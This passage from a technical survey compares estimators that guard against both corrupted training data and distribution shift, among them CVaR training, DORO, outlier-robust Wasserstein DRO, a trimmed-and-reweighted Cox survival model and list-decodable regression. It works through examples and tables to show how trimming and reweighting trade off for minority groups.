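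Knowing which group's labels may be wrong helps that group only if it has enough data. When Meyer and colleagues assumed that only the labels of Black people could be wrong, the share of robust predictions for White people in Wisconsin rose sharply, but the share for Black people hardly changed. In Georgia, the same assumption raised the share substantially for both groups.

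## Estimators designed for both corruption and shift

Methods that protect against corruption give less weight to the examples with the largest errors, while methods that prepare for the growth of a rare group give those examples more weight. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several estimators that try to handle both corruption and shift. They differ in the kind of shift they cover and in what the analyst must know before training.

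### Training on the worst losses

For sub-population shift, a natural set of distributions for DRO contains every distribution Q that makes up at least a share p of the training distribution P, so that

P = pQ + (1 − p)Q′

for some other distribution Q′. Any group of weight p or more belongs to this set. So does every new mix of groups in which no group's weight grows by more than a factor of 1/p.

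DRO minimizes the largest expected loss over this set. That loss equals the average of the worst p share of the losses, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With 1,000 examples and p = 0.05, CVaR is the average of the 50 largest losses, so it is an upper limit on the average loss of any group with at least 50 members, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. Other versions of DRO limit the variance of the new weights instead of their maximum, which amounts to limiting the χ² divergence.

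In the opposite-slope example, training on the 5% of points with the largest losses gives a slope of about 0.56 instead of 0.90. The minority's risk falls from 3.6 to 2.4, and the majority's rises from 0.02 to 0.21. The slope stays well above 0, where the worst-group risk is lowest, because at 0.56 about half of those points are majority members with extreme inputs.

The same rule is dangerous when some data are false. Suppose all the clean data follow y = x and 1% of the examples are false, all at the point (10, −10). Least squares gives a slope of about 0. CVaR training with p = 0.05 gives −0.61, because the false points are among the worst losses and get up to 20 times their usual weight. Trimming would drop these points instead. In a footnote, Li and colleagues describe CVaR training as "the opposite of robust estimation with data contamination".

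### Trimming before reweighting

*DORO*, the 2021 method by Zhai and colleagues, does the two operations in sequence. Its objective is the lowest CVaR that any 1 − ε share of the training data can have. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model and a loss that is a sum over examples, one can compute this by dropping the ε share with the highest losses and averaging the worst p share of the rest. Moving weight from a high-loss example to a low-loss one never raises the CVaR, so keeping the examples with the lowest losses minimizes it.

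Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute their losses under the current model.
2. Set aside the ε share with the highest losses.
3. Find the worst p share of the remaining losses.
4. Change the model slightly to lower the average of those losses, then draw a new batch.

With a batch of 1,000, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the algorithm sets aside 50 examples and uses the next 95 to update the model. The examples it sets aside can return in a later batch.

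For the false copies of (10, −10), DORO with ε = 0.01 removes all of them and returns a slope of 1. The opposite-slope data are harder, as a direct calculation with p = 0.05 shows:

| Method | Slope | Majority risk | Minority risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| CVaR training | 0.56 | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| DORO, ε = 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| DORO, ε = 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 4.0 |

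Trimming 1% of the data removes the minority members with the most extreme inputs and cancels most of the benefit of reweighting. Trimming 5% removes 89% of the minority, and the reweighting then acts on majority members with unusually large noise. The resulting fit is worse for the minority than least squares, but it is the right one if the minority points are corrupted. DORO cannot adapt to whichever case is true because both produce the same data.

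### What DORO guarantees

Zhai and colleagues prove three results for Huber contamination and losses that are never negative:

- The model that minimizes the DORO objective on contaminated data has a DRO risk on the clean population close to the lowest possible.
- No other method can improve on the order of the remaining error.
- The DORO objective on contaminated data, together with a term for the corruption, limits the worst-group risk on clean data.

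For CVaR, the third result has a short proof. The clean data and the data that DORO keeps each make up a 1 − ε share of the contaminated data, so they overlap in all but a share ε/(1 − ε) of the clean population. Take a group of weight p, and let B be the square root of the average squared loss on clean data. The group members inside the overlap contribute at most the CVaR of the kept data to the group's risk. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the members outside it contribute at most √(ε/(1 − ε)) · B/p. Hence

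group risk ≤ DORO objective + (B/p) · √(ε/(1 − ε)).

The theorem of Zhai and colleagues has an additional factor of 3 and implies that

group risk ≤ 3 × DORO objective + (3B/p) · √(ε/(1 − ε)).

The first result follows in the same way. The clean population is one of the distributions that DORO may keep, so the best model's DORO objective is at most its clean CVaR. The clean CVaR of the DORO minimizer therefore exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the corruption term.

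The √ε in this term is unavoidable if only the second moment of the loss is bounded. Suppose an ε share of the clean population has a loss of B/√ε under some model. These points add B² to the average squared loss, which the assumption permits, and about B√ε/p to the CVaR. An adversary can make the data look the same whether or not these points exist.

The corruption term is large for small groups. The smallest training group in CelebA has a weight of a little over 0.008. At p = 0.008 and ε = 0.005, the term in the theorem is

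(3/0.008) · √(0.005/0.995) · B ≈ 27B.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the risk of a group of weight p is at most B/√p, which is 11B here, even without robust training. The theorem's bound of 27B is therefore weaker than one that holds for any model with the same B. If the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, B is the square root of the average error rate, so 27B is below 100% only if the average error rate is below 0.14%.

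The theorem improves on the simple limit only if ε is below about p/9, or 0.09% for this group. Even without the factor of 3, the term is 8.9B, close to 11B. Much like the limits for hypercontractive inputs, it becomes useful only when ε is well below p. If ε is close to p, trimming can remove most of the group. In the CelebA case, DORO drops 0.5% of the data, which could include five eighths of a 0.8% group.

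B is also a problem in regression because Zhai and colleagues assume that a single value bounds every model, and squared error has no such bound when the coefficients can be arbitrarily large. Klivans and colleagues avoid this assumption by using hypercontractivity to bound the fourth power of the residual for each linear function. Li and colleagues object that DORO's assumptions are unconventional and that its guarantees do not reduce to the classical ones when there is no shift. They also point out that Zhai and colleagues give no error bound or running time for the training algorithm, so it may not find the model the theorems describe.

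### DORO on real data

Zhai and colleagues observed that DRO often had lower accuracy in practice than its theory suggests, and that the accuracy fluctuated during training. To test whether outliers were the cause, they removed the 1,000 of COMPAS's 5,049 training examples that had the highest loss under ordinary training. DRO then became much more stable. When they randomly flipped labels in the cleaned data, the instability returned.

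The label flips show that false labels can cause the problem. The removal test is weaker evidence that the original data contained many false records, because the criterion used to remove a fifth of the data also identifies badly fitted groups. If the 1,000 removed examples were mostly accurate records of people whose outcomes were hard to predict, removing them would also have made DRO more stable.

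On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for ordinary training, 66.4% for CVaR training and 72.2% for DORO with CVaR. Zhai and colleagues had not added false labels, so DORO's gain of about six percentage points over CVaR suggests that natural errors or ambiguous photographs harm CVaR training. But they chose the final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. An analyst without group labels would have to choose p, ε and the stopping time another way and might not reach 72.2%.

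### Shifts that move the inputs

DRO can also protect against small changes to individual examples. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the points of one must move to produce the other. Wasserstein DRO minimizes the largest expected loss over all distributions within distance ρ of the training distribution.

In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee extended Wasserstein DRO to data with outliers by changing the distance so that it ignores an ε share of the points. Li and colleagues argue that this model suits outliers in the future data better than false examples in the training data. As ρ approaches 0, the worst distribution in the set keeps the 1 − ε share of the examples with the largest losses. In the opposite-slope example at ε = 0.05, this gives a slope of about 0.90, although a robust estimator for the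 majority should return about 1. Li and colleagues also note that the error bound depends on the dimension of the data, which weakens it when there are many inputs.

The proposed method is designed for a setting in which an adversary first replaces an ε share of the training examples, and the clean population shifts by at most ρ after training. It must reduce to ordinary robust regression if ρ = 0 and to ordinary DRO if ε = 0.

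In the main version, the shift can move a person's inputs but not the label. Squared error does not work with this kind of shift. An adversary could move a tiny share δ of the population a distance ρ/δ, which is within the radius, and their average squared error would add about ρ²/δ to the risk. This grows without limit as δ shrinks. Under absolute error, the same move adds only ρ times the size of the coefficients. Li and colleagues therefore require a Lipschitz loss, one that grows at most in proportion to the error, and their examples include absolute error and the Huber loss. For absolute error and the usual straight-line distance, the worst case over the whole set equals

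E|y − ⟨β, x⟩| + ρ‖β‖,

so the analyst only has to fit a regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

The rest of the algorithm handles the false examples. It assigns each example a multiplier between −1 and 1, which acts roughly as the sign of its residual, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute a robust average of multiplier times input over the corrupted data, with a filter for mean estimation.
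2. Use this average to update the coefficients, taking the penalty into account.
3. Update each example's multiplier from its new residual.

Because the multipliers are bounded, a false label cannot pull the fit by more than the size of its input, and the products stay stable if the clean inputs are. The filter then limits the error of each average to order √ε. A suitable average of the coefficients from all rounds has an objective within order

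√ε · ‖β*‖ · (largest standard deviation of the inputs in any direction)

of the minimum, where β* is the best coefficient vector. The method needs about d log d/ε examples, or roughly 9,000 for 100 inputs and ε = 0.05 with a constant of 1. The proof requires inputs of bounded variance and makes no assumption about the labels.

This weak assumption is consistent with the earlier result that bounded variance is not enough for regression, because the theorem bounds the average absolute error rather than the estimate's distance from a true coefficient vector. A rare group with extreme inputs can have a large error as long as its contribution to the average is small.

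### Why these shifts differ from reweighted groups

A Wasserstein shift changes people's inputs slightly and can produce values that nobody had in the training population, whereas a change in group weights leaves each person's data the same. For example, if a new instrument reads 0.2 too high for every patient, the shift is small in Wasserstein distance, but no reweighting of the old records can reproduce it.

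Sometimes a minority group can grow while the population stays close to the original in Wasserstein distance. In the opposite-slope example, a minority member with input −x has the same label as a majority member with input x, apart from noise. We can therefore raise the minority's share from 5% to 20% by flipping the sign of the input for majority members who make up 15% of the population. This moves their inputs by 1.6 on average, so the distance is at most 0.15 × 1.6 = 0.24.

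With ρ = 0.24 and no corruption, the penalized regression returns a slope of 0.96. It guarantees an average absolute error of at most 0.39 after any shift within the radius, which is close to the actual error of 0.38 when the minority makes up 20% of the population. But the minority's own average error is 1.57, about twice the 0.80 it would be if the model predicted 0 for everyone.

If the labels of the growing group follow a different distribution, no radius is large enough, because moving inputs cannot change the labels. For example, if the minority's labels are 5 units higher than everybody else's, the distance to a population with a larger minority is infinite. Li and colleagues mention an extension in which labels can move too, and the distance for growth from 5% to 20% would then be 0.15 × 5 = 0.75.

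Protection against moving inputs can harm a rare group. In the hidden-direction example, only the rare group's data identify (0, 1) as the right vector, and the penalty pulls the two coefficients towards equal values. At ρ = 0.1, with clean data, the best vector under the penalty is about (0.33, 0.67). The rare group's average absolute error is then 1.5, three times the error of predicting 0 for everyone, though the group adds only 0.015 to the population's average.

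Li and colleagues reject divergence-based methods such as CVaR because these can amplify outliers. This objection applies to the false points at (10, −10). But CVaR's emphasis on high losses is the reason to use it for sub-population shift, where a neglected group shows up as a cluster of high losses. Li and colleagues' method is safer against false examples partly because it protects against a different shift from sub-population shift.

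In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) argue that group weights and the distributions within groups can both shift. Group DRO handles changes in group weights but remains vulnerable to changes within a group. They consider such changes frequent in minority groups, which have few training examples. They propose a two-level set of distributions, with one level for changes in group weights and the other for changes within groups.

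### A survival model with both protections

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues extended trimming and reweighting to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The usual method, the Cox model, gives each person a risk score. Its loss compares a person who has just had the event with everyone still at risk at that moment, so changing one person's weight changes other people's losses. DORO's rule of sorting the losses therefore no longer works.

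Their algorithm keeps two sets of weights. The first reduces the influence of outliers. The second concentrates on the worst-fitted p share, and the first set caps each person's weight in it. Each round raises the second-set weights of people who increase the total loss, up to their caps. It then lowers the caps of people whose extra weight would raise the loss most, and adjusts the model. Kim and colleagues prove that a version of this algorithm converges if it starts close enough to a suitable local minimum. They don't prove a bound on the error in any group.

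The experiments used the C-index to measure accuracy. This is the chance that the model gives the higher risk score to whichever of two people has the event first, and random guessing scores 0.5. In the main simulation, the training data had a 90% majority, an 8% minority with a different risk rule and 2% outliers, and the minority's share rose to 20% in the test data. The Cox model had a worst-group C-index of about 0.55, while the new method with ε = 0.05 came close to 0.70. Without trimming, the new method's results fluctuated strongly during training.

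A harder simulation shows how much the choice of ε matters. It had ten inputs, 500 training examples and event times missing for half the people. As before, 2% of the training data were outliers.

| Method | Overall C-index | Worst-group C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.787 | 0.456 |
| New method, ε = 0 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| New method, ε = 0.01 | 0.732 | 0.475 |
| New method, ε = 0.02 | 0.737 | 0.522 |
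| New method, ε = 0.05 | 0.764 | 0.458 |

The method did best for the worst group when ε equalled the true share of outliers. With ε = 0.05, it did no better for that group than the Cox model, probably because it also trimmed minority members. The results varied by 0.05 to 0.10 between the ten runs, so the evidence is only suggestive, and even 0.522 is barely better than guessing.

Kim and colleagues also ran tests on two medical datasets, METABRIC (breast cancer) and FLC (survival in the general population). They corrupted the training data by taking the 2% of patients with the highest predicted risk and replacing their survival times with ones that contradicted the prediction. The next table gives the C-index for linear models, averaged over ten runs. Robust-Cox protects only against outliers, and f-DRO, which uses the χ² divergence, protects only against sub-population shift.

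| Method | METABRIC, overall | METABRIC, worst group | FLC, overall | FLC, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.618 | 0.501 | 0.793 | 0.618 |
| Robust-Cox | 0.665 | 0.562 | 0.793 | 0.611 |
| f-DRO | 0.667 | 0.574 | 0.797 | 0.626 |
| New method | 0.684 | 0.613 | 0.798 | 0.631 |

The method clearly helped on METABRIC. On FLC, its gain of 0.005 over f-DRO is small next to the standard deviation of 0.036 between runs. Its predicted survival probabilities on FLC were also less accurate than the Cox model's, with an integrated Brier score (a measure of squared error) about a fifth higher. The false records favour a method that trims, because they contradict the fitted model by construction and so have a large effect on the loss. The test would be harder if the false records agreed with one another, as records from a group do.

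Kim and colleagues cite an independent method from the same year that also handles outliers before shift, described in *Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Huang, Lei and Shi, 2026). It uses a statistical criterion to reduce the influence of suspicious examples, then protects against changes to the inputs, such as rotated images. Huang, Lei and Shi aim to keep valid but unusual examples, and report better results than several robust baselines on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10 with mixed corruptions. Like Li and colleagues, they consider shifts in the inputs, not in the group weights. Their method requires a loss that is a sum over examples.

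### A list of answers

When more than half the data may be corrupted, a method can still aim for a short list of answers that contains an accurate one. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this problem. A share α of the examples, possibly far below one half, follows y = ⟨β, x⟩ with little noise, and the rest are arbitrary. The algorithm returns about 1/α vectors, at least one of which is close to β.

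The list can be short only if the inputs of the reliable examples are anti-concentrated, meaning that no weighted sum of an example's input features is close to zero for many of these examples. With exact labels, two different coefficient vectors can fit the same example only if the sum weighted by their difference is zero. Anti-concentration makes such examples rare, so two vectors that each fit an α share of the data fit almost entirely different examples. There can therefore be only about 1/α such vectors.

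Without this condition the list may have to be very long. Suppose the inputs record which of 20 equally common categories a person belongs to, and every category's true coefficient is 0 or 1. An adversary who controls half the data can give half the people in each category the label 0 and the other half the label 1. Each of the 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible coefficient vectors then fits exactly half the data.

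The algorithm uses the sum-of-squares method, with a weight of 0 or 1 for each example as in the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues. It looks for a pseudo-distribution that spreads its weight as evenly as possible over the examples, so that it cannot settle on one set of examples and ignore the others. Each example then votes for the average vector among the pseudo-solutions that include it, and a random sample of the votes makes up the list. For Gaussian inputs the running time is

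(d/α)^O(1/α⁸).

This is polynomial in d for a fixed α, but the exponent is a multiple of 256 at α = 1/2 and a multiple of 26 billion at α = 0.05. The problem is therefore solvable in principle, but nobody could run the algorithm with the proven constants.

For a population made of groups, a list has an advantage over a single line because the guarantee applies to any α share of the data that follows one line and has anti-concentrated inputs. We can therefore set α to the weight of the smallest group. In the opposite-slope example with α = 0.05, the list of about 20 slopes must include one near 1 and one near −1, whether the minority is genuine or false. The analyst can then use a few verified examples to decide which slopes describe real people. To predict a label, the analyst also needs to know the person's group.

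If the whole clean population counts as reliable, a list does not help in the hidden-direction example, because the difference between the two inputs is zero for 99% of the people, which makes the inputs far from anti-concentrated.

### What each method must know in advance

Each method requires information that the contaminated training data may not contain.

| Method | What the analyst must supply | What it then protects |
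|---|---|---|
| CVaR training | the smallest group weight p, and data without false examples | every group of weight at least p |
| DORO | p and ε, with ε well below p | every group of weight at least p, up to the corruption term |
| Li and colleagues | ε, the radius ρ, the spread of the inputs and the distance from the starting point to β* | the average loss when inputs move |
| Kim and colleagues | p and ε | the worst-fitted share p, without a proven error bound |
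| Karmalkar and colleagues | the share α of reliable examples and a known family of anti-concentrated inputs | any set of examples of share α that follows one line |

An analyst can sometimes choose p from outside knowledge, such as a census, or by deciding how small a group the model must serve. The radius ρ could come from known differences between instruments or sites. The corruption rate ε is harder to choose. In the opposite-slope example, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 moves the slope from 0.56 to 1.00, so the choice of ε effectively determines whether the minority is treated as a real group or as errors.

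Analysts usually choose such settings by testing each one on validation data. Kim and colleagues do this without group labels by choosing the setting with the lowest average loss on the worst 5% or 10% of validation examples. That works if the validation data are clean and contain enough members of the rare group. Corrupted validation examples would have some of the highest losses, so this criterion would favour models that fit them.

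Suppose that, in the opposite-slope example, the validation data have the same distribution as the training data. CVaR training without trimming finds a slope of 0.56, for which the worst 5% of the losses average 2.95. DORO with ε = 0.05 finds a slope of 1.00, for which they average 4.02. No trimming therefore scores better on the criterion, whether the minority is genuine or false. It is the better of the two settings for the worst group if the minority is genuine, but it raises the real population's risk from 0.01 to 0.21 if the minority is false.
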